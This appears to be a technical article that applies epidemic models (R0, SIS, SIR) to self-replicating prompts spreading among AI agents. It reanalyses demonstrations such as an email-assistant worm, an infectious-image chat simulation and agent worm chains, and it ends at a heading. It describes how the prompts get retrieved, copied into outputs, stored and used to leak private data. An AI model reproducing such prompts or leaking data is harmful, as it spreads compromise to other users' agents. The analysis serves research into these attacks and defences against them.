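# Estimating reproduction numbers from demonstrations of self-replicating prompts

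## What a reproduction number measures and what a self-replicating prompt does

The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes when everyone else can still catch the infection. It comes from the mathematical study of disease, where researchers use it to distinguish infections that can start an epidemic from those that die out. Since 2024 computer scientists have also applied it to self-replicating prompts, which are pieces of text or images that make an AI agent pass on working copies of them to other agents.

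The demonstrations took place in closed tests. OpenAI has also reported that such prompts emerged while it trained its own models against simulated attacks, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of assistants whose users exchange files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. It is now fairly easy to show that a prompt can pass from one agent to another, but harder to determine whether it would keep spreading through a population. R0 is the usual measure of that spread.

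### How a prompt gets from one agent to the next

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model receives text, and sometimes images, and the surrounding software lets it take actions such as sending a message, opening a file or running a command. The model itself retains nothing between conversations, so many agents have a memory outside the model, which the software feeds back in later. The agents tested in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lose their chat context after every session and depend on a few files for continuity. In the *Agent Smith* simulation (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the memory is a short queue of recent chat and an album of recent images, and when either is full, each new item replaces the oldest. OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform attacked in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), loads a set of text files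 into the model's instructions at the start of each session.

Memory gives a self-replicating prompt time to spread. An agent reads the text, for instance in an email or a shared document, and either the model writes it to memory or the software stores everything that arrives. Later, often during an unrelated task, the stored copy re-enters the model's context and the agent reproduces it in whatever it is writing. A second agent reads that output and the cycle starts again. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same throughout.

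Reading the prompt is only the first step of the cycle, which can break at any point. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates exposure from adoption because an agent may see an unsafe plan and decline to follow it. The paper also separates both from the origin of the first bad plan, or seed. R0 measures only how many agents one seed goes on to affect, which doesn't depend on how often new seeds arise.

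Only carriers matter for a reproduction number. A carrier is an agent that holds a copy it could pass on, whether or not its behaviour has visibly changed. Gu and colleagues instead call an agent infected only if it both holds the image and produces the harmful output, so their headline count leaves out carriers without symptoms. *Share-Borne AI Virus* deals with the opposite case, in which an assistant's memory keeps the attacker's goal but loses the instruction to pass it on, so the assistant has changed but is no longer infectious.

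### The quantities and how they combine

A contact is one event in which a copy could pass between agents, such as a chat, an email or the reading of a shared file. The researcher chooses which event to count, and the choice affects every later number. For example, counting each correspondent instead of each email gives fewer contacts, each with a larger chance of transmission. The contact rate is the number of contacts an agent has per time step. The transmission probability, T, is the chance that one contact between a carrier and a clean agent makes the clean agent a carrier.

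Security papers more often report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials that met the study's own definition of success. This rate equals T only if each trial is one contact and success means the target became a carrier. A trial that allows several attempts includes several contacts.

Carriers can also lose their copy of the prompt, for example when it falls out of a full memory or somebody deletes it. The recovery probability, gamma, is the chance of this per time step, and the infectious period, D, is the average time an agent can pass the prompt on. If gamma is constant, D = 1/gamma, so an agent with a one-in-five chance per step of losing its copy carries it for five steps on average. If nothing removes the copy, D has no finite value unless something else, such as the end of the deployment, limits it.

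The three quantities multiply:

**R0 = contacts per step × T × D**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a carrier has 2 contacts per step, T is 0.2 and D is 5 steps. The carrier then creates 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 new carriers per step, or 0.4 × 5 = 2 over five steps, so R0 = 2. As long as nearly all the other agents are clean, one carrier leads on average to two, those two to four, and those four to eight. Halving any one of the three factors lowers R0 to 1.

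Qu and Ashwath (2026), in *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R0 Across Compartmental Disease Models*, derive this product from a standard disease model with an incubation stage. Their version has an extra factor, the chance that a newly infected individual survives long enough to become infectious. The rough equivalent of not surviving, for an agent, is storing the text but losing it before it next writes anything. Without the extra factor, D has to be shortened to account for such losses.

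In Gu and colleagues' paper, beta is a probability per chat, so it corresponds to T. In Pereira's lecture notes, *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025), beta is a rate that already includes the number of contacts, so using it in the product above would count the contacts twice.

R0 describes the start of an outbreak. Later, some of a carrier's contacts are with agents that already hold the prompt, and those contacts cause no new infections. In a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other, the reproduction number at a later point is R0 times the share of agents that can still catch the prompt. If R0 is 2 and half of the agents already carry the prompt, that number is 1. Researchers who count infections in an actual run therefore approximate R0 with the early reproduction number, which is the average number of agents that the early carriers infected. Many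 epidemiologists call the later value the "effective" reproduction number, but Pereira uses that phrase for an R0 adjusted for the structure of the population.

R0 also does not measure how fast an infection spreads. For a given R0, the speed depends on the generation interval, which is the time between an agent's infection and the infections that it causes. In the invented example, each carrier adds 0.4 carriers per step and has a 0.2 chance of recovering, so the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 per step. Halving the contacts to 1 per step and doubling D to 10 steps leaves R0 at 2 but lowers this growth factor to 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Starting from one carrier, with an unlimited supply of clean agents, the faster version averages about 38 carriers after 20 steps and the slower one about 7. Estimating R0 from an observed growth curve therefore also requires some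 information about timing.

Some experiments follow a chain instead of a population. A hop is one successful passage from an agent to the next, and the continuation probability is the chance that a chain which has reached one hop reaches the next. Unlike R0, this probability cannot exceed 1. A chain experiment that offers each carrier only one successor cannot show how many agents the carrier would have infected without that limit. R0 is also an average, so it does not show how unevenly carriers infect others. The dispersion parameter, kappa, measures this unevenness, and a low value means that a few carriers cause most of the infections.

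### Two models of an outbreak

The SIS model suits infections that leave no immunity, so an agent goes from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. Pereira gives computer viruses as one example. Let I be the share of agents that carry the prompt and let b be contacts per step times T. Carriers create new carriers at the rate b × I × (1 − I) and recover at the rate gamma × I. When I is very small, the first rate exceeds the second only if b/gamma, which is R0, is greater than 1. The outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1. If R0 is above 1, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 1/R0, which is one half when R0 = 2, though individual agents keep losing the prompt and catching it again. The random pair chats in *Agent Smith* follow this model, with half a transmitting contact per agent per round because only the agent that asks the questions can infect its partner. *Catching the Infection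 Before It Spreads* (2026), a paper on defences, adopts the condition that the prompt spreads in such chats only if the infection probability is more than twice the recovery probability, which is equivalent to R0 > 1.

In the SIR model, recovered agents become immune or leave the population, so the number of susceptible agents can only shrink. The threshold is again R0 = 1. Above it, the number of carriers rises until the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, then declines, and the outbreak always ends. With R0 = 2, Pereira's formulas give a peak at which about 15% of agents carry the prompt at once, and about 80% have carried it at some point by the end. In the SIS model with the same R0, the outbreak does not end, and the share of agents carrying the prompt stays at half indefinitely.

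The choice of model depends on whether a recovered agent can be infected again. If the agent has only lost the copy from its memory, the next message can reinfect it, as in SIS. If its operator has installed a filter that stops the prompt, or has disconnected the agent, SIR is closer. SIS looks like the more natural starting point for most of the set-ups that researchers have tested so far. Files complicate both models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that a contaminated document stays in circulation and can reinfect an assistant after somebody has reset its memory.

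R0 is an average, so even when it is well above 1, a lone carrier may lose its copy before passing it on. Qu and Ashwath add that the threshold at R0 = 1 only governs what happens after a small introduction. In some more elaborate models, an infection with R0 below 1 can sustain itself if it starts with enough carriers. This does not happen in the basic SIS and SIR models, but it could matter if an attacker can seed many agents at once.

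### Why a prompt has no R0 of its own

A prompt has no R0 of its own, because each factor in the product formula depends on something outside the prompt.

T depends on the model that reads the text as much as on the text. Wu and colleagues gave agents the record of a half-finished, unsafe piece of work and told them to continue. The share that carried out the prohibited action ranged from 40% to 95% across four model set-ups. This suggests that the recipient can make a large difference, but the experiment did not test whether recipients passed anything on, so these shares are not values of T for a self-replicating prompt. The shared-file study used a separately developed prompt for each of its four main models, so each of its figures applies to a specific combination of prompt and model.

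D depends largely on how the agent's memory works. In *Agent Smith*, a shorter image album tends to clear the same image sooner. The contact rate is a property of the deployment. Wu and colleagues ran a test without a language model, in which two software containers that looked separate exchanged data over a default network connection. Switching off the receiver's network stopped the exchange. If that connection were the only route between two agents, cutting it would bring R0 to zero without any change to the prompt or the model.

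Anyone reporting a figure such as "R0 = 2" therefore needs to specify the model, the memory settings and the contact pattern. Applying the figure to another deployment requires re-estimating any factors that have changed, which may well be all of them.

### The main demonstrations

The published demonstrations differ on nearly all of these points. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, presents one of the best known, an email worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the worm's test bed as 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, with assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve it when they draft new mail. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) used text in direct messages between connected agents, while *Agent Smith* used an infectious image.

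A study's design partly determined what it could measure. Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, expected the number of carriers of a successful prompt to multiply beyond what they could simulate, so they fixed the number of interactions at each hop. This kept the experiment small enough to simulate and let them measure transmission from hop to hop, but it meant they could not observe a population of carriers growing.

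| Study | Year | Kind of agent | Population | Contact | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 2024 | Chat agents with an image album and recent chat history | Mostly 256, up to one million | Chat between random pairs, one per round | Transmission and growth; recovery varied through album length |
| Cohen, Bitton and Nassi | 2025 | Email assistants that retrieve stored mail | Mail of 20 employees; chain of 20 hops | An email | Transmission |
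| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | OpenClaw agents with lasting configuration files, on five models | Chains of up to 5 hops | A message in a shared channel | Transmission |
| *Mind Viruses* | 2026 | Agents with memory files that persist between sessions | Fixed number of interactions per hop | A text chat between two agents | Transmission |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 2026 | Personal assistants with private memory | 3–12 agents; also 12 runs with 30 | Reading a file that another assistant wrote | Transmission, retention in memory, growth |

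## Measuring transmission per contact in the email assistant tests

The transmission probability, T, is a fraction, so its value depends on what a researcher counts in the numerator and denominator. Neither choice is obvious for email assistants. An assistant can store a contaminated email (one that contains the self-replicating prompt) and never use it. It can also do what the attacker wants without copying the prompt, or copy the prompt into a draft that its user never sends. The denominator could be the number of contaminated emails that assistants received, the number of times the software retrieved one from storage, or the total number of messages that the assistants generated.

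### How one set of trials gives several values of T

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher sends one contaminated email to each of 100 clean assistants, and 90 of them store it. Each of the 90 then writes ten messages, 900 in total. The software retrieves the contaminated email for 300 of these messages. The model leaks private data, as the attacker intended, in 240 of the 300, and it includes a complete working copy of the prompt in 180 of the 300. The 180 copies come from 75 assistants, because some assistants never produce one and others produce several.

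| Counted as a success | Counted below the line | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant holds a copy | Contaminated emails received | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Assistant passes on at least one copy | Contaminated emails received | 75 / 100 | 0.75 |
| Message leaks data | Messages generated | 240 / 900 | 0.27 |
| Message contains a working copy | Messages with the contaminated email retrieved | 180 / 300 | 0.60 |
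| Message contains a working copy | Messages generated | 180 / 900 | 0.20 |

A paper could report any of these as its success rate. A victim would probably care most about the leaks, but at least 60 of the leaking messages contained no copy of the prompt, so they could not spread it.

The definition of a contact changes T but not the number of new carriers, as long as T and the contact count use the same definition. This example assumes that every message goes to a different clean assistant and that nine in ten recipients store what they get, as before. If a contact is the arrival of a contaminated email, T is 0.9 and each carrier makes 180/90 = 2 contacts over its ten messages, which gives 1.8 new carriers. If a contact is any message that a carrier writes, T is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and ten contacts again give 1.8. Mixing the definitions by multiplying 0.9 by ten messages gives 9 new carriers,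 which is five times too many.

For email, it is usually more convenient to treat each message a carrier writes as a contact, because anyone with a mail log can count those messages without knowing which ones contained the prompt.

### The Enron trials

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested an email assistant on emails from Enron employees. They posted the paper in March 2024 and a second version, with a much larger test, in January 2025.

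For the second version, the researchers picked 20 employees at random and took 50 received and 50 sent emails from each, 2,000 in total. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, which adds stored documents relevant to a task to a language model's input. An embedding model turns every email into a list of numbers, and the software picks the k emails whose numbers are most similar to those of the task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then writes the message with those emails in its input.

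The researchers put one contaminated email into each employee's store themselves. They gave the assistant three jobs: writing a new email from a subject line, enriching the text of an email the employee had written, and replying to an email the employee had received. Each job covered 50 emails for each of the 20 employees, for a total of 1,000 trials per job and 3,000 overall. In each trial, they left the email used for the task out of the store, so the software searched 100 emails, one of them contaminated.

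Retrieval counted as a success if the contaminated email was among the k emails the software picked. Replication succeeded only if the output contained an exact copy of the prompt. The payload (the harmful part of the attack) succeeded if the output included at least one private item from the other emails. Multiplying the three rates gave a combined success rate.

When the software retrieved 20 emails, the combined rate was around 20% for both replies and enriched emails. It was lower for new emails, because a subject line alone seldom resembled the contaminated email closely enough for the software to retrieve it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm should reach a new client about once in every five emails that a user receives or sends.

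Every trial generated a message, so the 20% is a share of messages generated rather than emails received. A user who answers only a third of incoming mail would pass the prompt on by reply about once per 15 emails received. The trials also did not show that new clients would be infected, because they included no second assistant. The researchers counted outputs that contained a copy of the prompt and inferred new infections from that count.

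### Four steps inside one transmission

If a contact is a message that a carrier writes to a clean assistant, four things have to happen before the recipient becomes a carrier:

**T = retrieved × copied × sent × stored**

Each term is the probability that its step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Storage comes last here because it turns the recipient into a carrier.

The Enron trials measured the first two terms and treated the other two as certain. This makes the 20% too low in one respect and too high in another.

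The combined rate is too low as a measure of retrieval and copying. The researchers counted only exact copies, and they point out that a slightly altered copy might work just as well, so their replication rate is a lower bound. The combined rate also includes the payload, which T should leave out because a message that carries the prompt without leaking anything can still infect the recipient. Multiplying separate rates adds a smaller error. If copying and leaking each succeeded 80% of the time and always succeeded or failed together, both would succeed in 80% of cases, but the product would be 64%. The first version of the paper avoids this by multiplying the retrieval rate by the share of outputs that did both.

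This figure is too high to use as T for a working office because the assistant only drafts messages, and the user can see both the prompt and the leaked data in the draft. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, adding that an attacker could hide the prompt but that the leaked data would stay visible. If users caught and deleted half of the contaminated drafts, T would fall by half, but nobody measured how often users would do this.

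Storage could also fail if the assistant stores only emails from known senders, or only sent emails and those the user has answered, which the paper considers as a defence. This would lower the last term, though probably by more for the attacker's original email than for later copies, which tend to come from colleagues who are already known senders.

The contact count should account for whether the recipient is still clean, because T is defined for clean recipients. A researcher who counts only messages to clean assistants and then multiplies T by the share of assistants that are clean corrects for infected recipients twice. Recipients who have no AI assistant should also be accounted for only once, in the contact count.

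### Mailbox size and the number of emails retrieved

The retrieval term depends more than any other on the test setup. As a benchmark, software that picked k emails at random from a store of N would include the contaminated one with probability k/N. In the Enron trials, k was 20 and N was 100, so this probability would be 20%.

This is also roughly the combined rate that Cohen and colleagues report. In the chain test discussed below, where they placed the contaminated email in the model's input themselves, more than 90% of chains still produced both the copy and the leak after ten hops. If copying was nearly as reliable in the single-step trials, most of the losses happened at retrieval, and the contaminated email was retrieved little more often than chance would predict. The "one in five" would then depend heavily on the decision to retrieve 20 emails from a store of 100.

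Their other retrieval figures fall on both sides of the benchmark. They tested the contaminated email with five harmless openings of equal length. With 70% of the mailbox retrieved, the software retrieved the email in 77.1% of trials with one opening and 19.5% with another. They also compared five embedding models with 60% of the mailbox retrieved. The software retrieved the email 57.1% of the time with Google's model, 34.7% with the middle-sized model in the GTE family, and 19.9% with the smallest GTE model. So the same email can have very different values of T in two offices that use the same language model but different search software.

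If retrieval stays near k/N, T shrinks as the mailbox grows. With 20 emails retrieved, k/N is 2% for a mailbox of 1,000 emails and 0.2% for one of 10,000. Many working mailboxes are at least that large, so applying T = 0.2 to them could overstate transmission by a factor of ten or a hundred.

There are two reasons not to rely on that reduction. First, similarity search ranks emails rather than drawing them at random, so an email that ranks first for common requests will be retrieved however many others are in the store. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports retrieval close to 100% across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models for texts designed to be found. Second, the trials held the number of copies at one, but a carrier can accumulate more. The email clients that Cohen and colleagues describe store sent mail as well as received mail, so each contaminated message a carrier sends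 adds another copy to its own store. With five copies and a 2% chance of retrieving each, the chance of retrieving at least one is nearly 10%, if the draws are independent.

Retrieving more emails raises the chance of finding the contaminated one, but it can also make the model less likely to copy it. The first version of the paper shows this trade-off most clearly. In it, Cohen and colleagues used 50 emails from one author's academic account, half received and half sent. They tested only replies, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. For each of the 25 received emails, they tried ten values of k from 5 to 50, which they count as 250 queries. The store held 50 emails including the contaminated one, so k = 50 always retrieved it. Their results for Gemini Pro follow, with the random benchmark added.

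| Emails retrieved, of 50 | Random benchmark | Contaminated email retrieved | Copied, with data leaked | Transmission as the authors state it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 10–30% | 5–10% | 100% | Once per 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 40–60% | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once per 2–5 emails received |
| 35–50 | 70–100% | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once per 10 emails received |

T was therefore highest at intermediate values of k. The stated rate for 20–30 emails looks slightly too high. If retrieval rose and copying fell steadily across that range, T would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% at the low end and 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% at the high end, or about once per four to six emails.

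For GPT-4 the pattern was the same up to ten retrieved emails. Beyond that, the paper reports copying rates of 30–50% for one range of k and 0–30% for another. These ranges of k overlap, so the results don't support a firm value of T for long inputs. The contaminated email's position among the others made no difference to GPT-4, but it strongly affected Gemini Pro when k was 30 or 50.

The drop in copying may have been a weakness of that generation of models. In the second version, Gemini 1.5 Flash still copied reliably for about the first ten hops, even with 100 emails in its input. For such a model, retrieving more emails would simply raise T.

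### How many messages a carrier needs at T = 0.2

R0 is contacts per step × T × D. Contacts per step × D is the total number of messages, M, that a carrier writes to clean assistants while it is infectious, so R0 = T × M. If we take T = 0.2 per message at face value, R0 exceeds 1 only when M is greater than 5.

The threshold applies to the whole infectious period, so five messages in a day and five in a month count the same. It also assumes that each message goes to a different recipient, since a second copy sent to the same colleague cannot create a second carrier. If only one in ten of a user's correspondents has a vulnerable assistant, the user has to write more than 50 messages. With T = 0.02, the random benchmark for a mailbox of 1,000 emails, M has to exceed 50 even if every correspondent has a vulnerable assistant.

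"Once in every five emails" is an average, so a carrier that emails five clean recipients has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of infecting at least one of them. Even a carrier that writes ten messages, for which R0 would be 2, has an 11% chance of infecting nobody.

### The 20-hop chains

A separate experiment measured how well the prompt survives repeated copying. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in a random order. They took the subject of an email the first employee had sent and had the model write a new message on it, with the contaminated email and k − 1 relevant emails in its input. They treated the output as an email to the next employee, where it became the new contaminated email, and repeated the process through the last employee. They ran 50 random orders, which gave 50 chains of 20 hops and 1,000 generated messages.

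The researchers put the contaminated email in the model's input at every hop, so the chains leave out retrieval. As in the single-step trials, the researchers also assumed that emails would be sent and stored.

The tests compared four models with k fixed at 10. The success rate stayed around 100% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% by the 20th hop for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An output counted as a success only if it contained both a copy of the prompt and some leaked data.

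The 64% most likely means that 32 of the 50 chains were still working at the 20th hop. A chain that has lost the prompt cannot get it back, so success at that hop normally depends on success at all the earlier ones. On this reading, the average chance of surviving one hop is the 20th root of 0.64, or about 0.978. With 50 chains, a 95% interval for survival to the 20th hop runs from roughly 50% to 76%, which corresponds to 0.966 to 0.986 per hop. If the 64% instead counted only chains that had reached the 20th hop, taking the root would be wrong and overall survival would be lower.

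A single per-hop figure also assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every hop, but the results for different values of k make this doubtful. In that part of the test, the success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th. Staying above 90% for 11 hops requires an average success rate of at least 0.99 per hop, while falling from there to 40% in nine more hops implies an average of at most about 0.91. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output, but randomness of a constant size would have broken chains at the same rate from the start. Perhaps something builds up along the chain, such as extra text around the prompt or small errors in it. The test therefore doesn't support applying the 0.978 per-hop figure to a chain of 40 hops.

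The value 0.978 is an average continuation probability, and estimating one properly requires care with chains that the researcher cuts short. It supplies only the copying term of T, which is 0.196 after multiplying by the 20% retrieval rate. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with a model that never fails to copy would raise T only to 0.2, so transmission in those mailboxes would barely change. The gap between the two kinds of test is very large over a whole chain. If each carrier wrote a single message and retrieval worked one time in five, the chance of 20 hops in a row would be about one in 100 trillion, even with perfect copying.

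### What the tests could not measure

Neither experiment tested a connected population. The 3,000 single-step trials used 20 separate mailboxes, and none of the outputs reached another mailbox. The chains linked the employees, but each employee appeared once, received one email and wrote one, so the number of new infections per step could not grow, even in chains that never failed.

Neither test included recovery, so neither provides an estimate of D. Nothing in the tests could remove the prompt. The stores did not fill up, no user deleted anything, and the researchers specified no time limit after which old mail would drop out of the search.

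The tests also don't measure the contact rate. The researchers took 50 emails of each kind per employee, regardless of how much email that person actually handled, and the random orders did not reflect who wrote to whom at Enron. The prompt also can't affect the contact rate in this design, because it changes what a message contains, while the user and the email software determine where and when the message is sent.

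The first version of the paper includes a design in which the prompt does affect contacts. An image attached to an email led the assistant, which ran on the open model LLaVA, to classify the email as one to forward. The model then chose recipients from the user's recent correspondence. This design has no retrieval step, and a single email could go to several people, so both T and the number of contacts would need new estimates. Cohen and colleagues did not measure a propagation rate for it, reasoning that forwarding follows automatically once the classification succeeds.

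Only the later conference version makes a claim about growth. Cohen (2025), in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, reports that each client compromises 20 new clients within the first one to three days. This figure is similar in form to a reproduction number, and it depends on the contact rate as well as on T. At T = 0.2, infecting 20 new clients would take about 100 messages to different clean assistants, or 33 to 100 a day. A user who sends ten such messages a day would infect two to six clients in the same period.

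## Reading growth from the random pair-chat simulation

The email experiments tested whether an assistant copies a prompt, but their design kept the number of carriers from multiplying. *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues) simulated a population of agents that chat in random pairs, in which carriers could multiply. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that reads text and images, so the infection figures are now mainly of historical interest. But *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reused the set-up and its equations to test a defence, and the 2026 paper *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* still uses the same pair chats.

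### One round of chat

Each agent had a name, a personality, a record of its last three chats, and an album of ten images. Most tests used 256 agents. The largest used 2²⁰ (slightly over a million) and took nearly a month to run 32 rounds on eight data-centre graphics processors.

At the start of every round, the software randomly made half of the agents questioners and the other half answerers, and paired them off. Each pair then had one chat:

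1. The questioner wrote a short plan describing the image it wanted to talk about.
2. A retrieval program picked the image in the questioner's album that best matched the plan.
3. The questioner asked a question about the image, and the software sent both to the answerer.
4. The answerer replied. The software added the exchange to both agents' chat records, but it added the image only to the answerer's album.

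Because of the last step, the infectious image can spread only from a questioner to an answerer. Gu and colleagues chose this rule to make spreading harder.

If we count only the chats in which a carrier asks the questions, T is the chance that the retrieval program picks the infectious image from the carrier's album. Gu and colleagues measured it this way. Of the four steps in the email tests, only retrieval can fail here, because the software copies, sends and stores the image every time. It also passes on the image file itself, so the copies don't degrade from one agent to the next.

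### Carrying the image and producing harmful output

The simulation's equations track c, the share of agents that carry the image, but its published infection curves show the share that produce the harmful text the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues call producing this text "showing symptoms" and use alpha for the probability that a carrier does so. The infected share in their curves is therefore alpha × c. Alpha has no effect on R0, which depends only on carriers.

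The researchers counted an output as harmful only if it matched the target text exactly, and they reported two measures of infection. The current infection share is the share of agents that produced the target text in a given round. The cumulative share is the share that had produced it at least once by that round. The cumulative share can never fall, even if every agent has since lost the image, so only the current share can show an outbreak shrinking.

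Both totals differ slightly from the number of carriers. When a questioner sends the image, both agents in the chat normally produce the harmful text, so each chat adds either two agents or none to the current total. That total omits carriers that answer a clean questioner and includes clean answerers that have only just received the image. These errors cancel on average, so if T and alpha are close to 1, the current share is a fair estimate of the share of carriers at the start of the round. The cumulative share also includes agents that caught the image during the round, so it is about one round ahead of the current share.

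### The recurrence and its threshold

With N agents, there are N/2 chats per round. A chat creates a new carrier if the questioner carries the image, the answerer is clean and the retrieval program picks the image. The probability of all three is c × (1 − c) × T. Multiplying by N/2 chats and dividing by N agents gives the expected rise in the share of carriers, T × c × (1 − c)/2. Over the same round, a share gamma of the existing carriers lose the image. Together these give the recurrence, a formula for computing each round from the one before:

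**c(t+1) = (1 − gamma) × c(t) + T × c(t) × (1 − c(t)) / 2**

The actual number of new carriers varies around this expected value, but in a large population the variation is small relative to the total.

The factor of one half accounts for a carrier asking the questions in only half of the rounds, on average. Leaving it out would double the estimate of R0. If answerers could also infect questioners, every chat would be a transmitting contact and the factor would not be needed.

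Early in an outbreak nearly all agents are clean, so 1 − c is close to 1 and the number of carriers multiplies each round by

**growth factor = 1 + T/2 − gamma**

This exceeds 1 only if T is greater than 2 × gamma. The product formula for R0 leads to the same threshold. Half a transmitting contact per round, times T, times an average infectious period of 1/gamma rounds, gives

**R0 = T / (2 × gamma)**

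Gu and colleagues illustrate the equations with T = 0.8, gamma = 0.1 and alpha = 0.95. R0 is then 4, so the share of carriers settles at 1 − 1/4 = 75%, and the share showing symptoms at 0.95 × 75%, or about 71%.

They also turn the threshold into a design rule for defences. If a defence keeps T at or below 2 × gamma, the image will eventually disappear, though this can take a long time when T is exactly at the threshold. With T = 0.2 and gamma = 0.1, their solution implies that a population that starts half infected still has about 8% carriers after 100 rounds.

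### The schedule caps growth at 1.5 per round

The growth factor is at most 1.5 on average, even for a perfect image (T = 1 and gamma = 0), because a carrier asks questions in half of the rounds and reaches one agent each time. In a single round, the number of carriers could double if every carrier were a questioner with a clean partner.

The cap comes entirely from the chat schedule. If answerers could also infect questioners, it would rise to 2 with the same image and model. Time is measured in rounds of chat, which have no fixed length in hours, so "exponentially fast" in the paper's title describes how carriers multiply from round to round. Converting this to days would require knowing how often real agents talk to each other.

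The paper's own predictions run faster than the cap allows. To get a formula for any round without computing all the earlier ones, Gu and colleagues replaced the recurrence with a differential equation, in which time runs continuously. Its solution when R0 is above 1, slightly rearranged, is

**c(t) = K / (1 + (K/c(0) − 1) × e^(−s × t))**

where K = 1 − 1/R0 and s = T/2 − gamma. This is a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at rate s and then flattens out at K.

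In the simulation, an agent that receives the image in one round cannot pass it on until the next. In the continuous version, a newly infected agent starts infecting others immediately, so growth compounds within the round. With T = 1 and no recovery, the continuous growth factor per round is e^0.5, or about 1.65, instead of 1.5.

This affects one of the paper's best-known claims, that infecting a billion agents from a single carrier takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. The 14 is ln(1000)/0.5, the time the continuous version needs to grow a thousandfold. If the number of carriers instead multiplies by 1.5 each round, the same growth takes ln(1000)/ln(1.5), or about 17 rounds. The paper's broader point still holds, because the number of rounds rises only with the logarithm of the population.

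The two formulas differ most in the middle of an outbreak. The table below shows the share of agents that each formula predicts will carry the image when one agent in 1,024 starts with it, T = 1 and nothing removes it. These figures were calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Round | Recurrence | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 14 | 24% | 52% |
| 18 | 69% | 89% |
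| 22 | 96.3% | 98.3% |

The largest run started from this share, with 1,024 carriers, and its current infection share was 96.2% at round 22. Runs with about 131,000 and 16,000 agents started from the same share and reached 96.0% and 95.0%. The recurrence with T = 1 therefore fits the largest run almost exactly, while the logistic curve is about two percentage points too high.

The two-point error grows when a researcher estimates T from the data. Fitting the logistic curve to the 96.2% would give T of about 0.92. Fitting it to early growth by a factor of 1.5 per round would give 2 × ln(1.5), or about 0.81. Both estimates understate how infectious the image was.

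Gu and colleagues compared their continuous solution with a simulation of 16,384 agents that used preset probabilities, and found a good fit. But by default, that comparison started with half of the agents already carrying the image, and the formulas barely differ at that level. With the illustrative values above, the recurrence gives 55.0% carriers after one round and the logistic curve gives 54.7%. A comparison that starts with very few carriers is a much better test of early growth.

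### The measured infection curves

Gu and colleagues ran the main test with 256 agents under two kinds of instructions. One kind led to short, fairly similar chats, which they call low diversity. The other told agents to play their roles, which led to longer and more varied chats. They tested four versions of the image and averaged each version's results over five target texts. The ranges in the table cover the four versions.

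| Chats | Infection share | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Current | 14% | 90–91% | 99% |
| Low diversity | Cumulative | 23% | 94% | 99.6% |
| High diversity | Current | 10–12% | 81–87% | 98–99% |
| High diversity | Cumulative | 17–21% | 88–92% | 99.5–99.6% |

For comparison, an attacker who compromised one agent per round with an image that could not spread would reach 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds. Two simpler attacks, one with instructions written in an image and one with instructions in text, infected no agents.

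Starting from one carrier in 256, with T = 1 and no recovery, the recurrence predicts 9% carriers at round 8 and 83% at round 16. The low-diversity runs were ahead of this, at 14% and 91%. This is consistent with the cap, which applies to average growth. If the first carrier asks the questions in both of the first two rounds, and its first recruit also asks in the second, there are four carriers after two rounds instead of the average 2.25, and the outbreak keeps that head start. Averaging across the runs does little to smooth out such luck, because their near-identical results suggest that they shared one pairing schedule.

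Starting the recurrence at the 14% share measured in round 8 removes the effect of early luck. It then predicts a current share of 90.6% at round 16, and the measured share was 90.4–90.6%. The close agreement is probably a coincidence, since the same calculation with the cumulative share predicts 96% against a measured 94%. Growth between these rounds was still close to the maximum that the schedule allows.

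The same was nearly true of the more varied chats. From their current shares at round 8, the recurrence with T = 1 predicts 83–88% at round 16, one to three percentage points more than the researchers measured. A T of about 0.95 to 0.98 would explain the gap. So most of the difference between the two kinds of chat had already appeared by round 8. In those early rounds there were few carriers, and a missed transmission or an unlucky pairing slowed the spread most. Comparing only the shares at round 16 would therefore exaggerate the effect of chat diversity on T.

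The undefended runs in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* provide a further check on the recurrence. They used 128 agents, four of which started with the image. The recurrence predicts 51% carriers at round 8, and the current share was 47–55%, depending on the version of the image.

When T is close to 1 and agents rarely lose the image, the recurrence contains almost nothing except the pairing rule, so a good fit mainly confirms that the software pairs agents as described. A good fit can't show that agents in a real deployment would behave this way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both their study and *Agent Smith* used a single experimental environment, and that agents following other procedures could produce different results.

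### Cases where the image spread but harmful output fell

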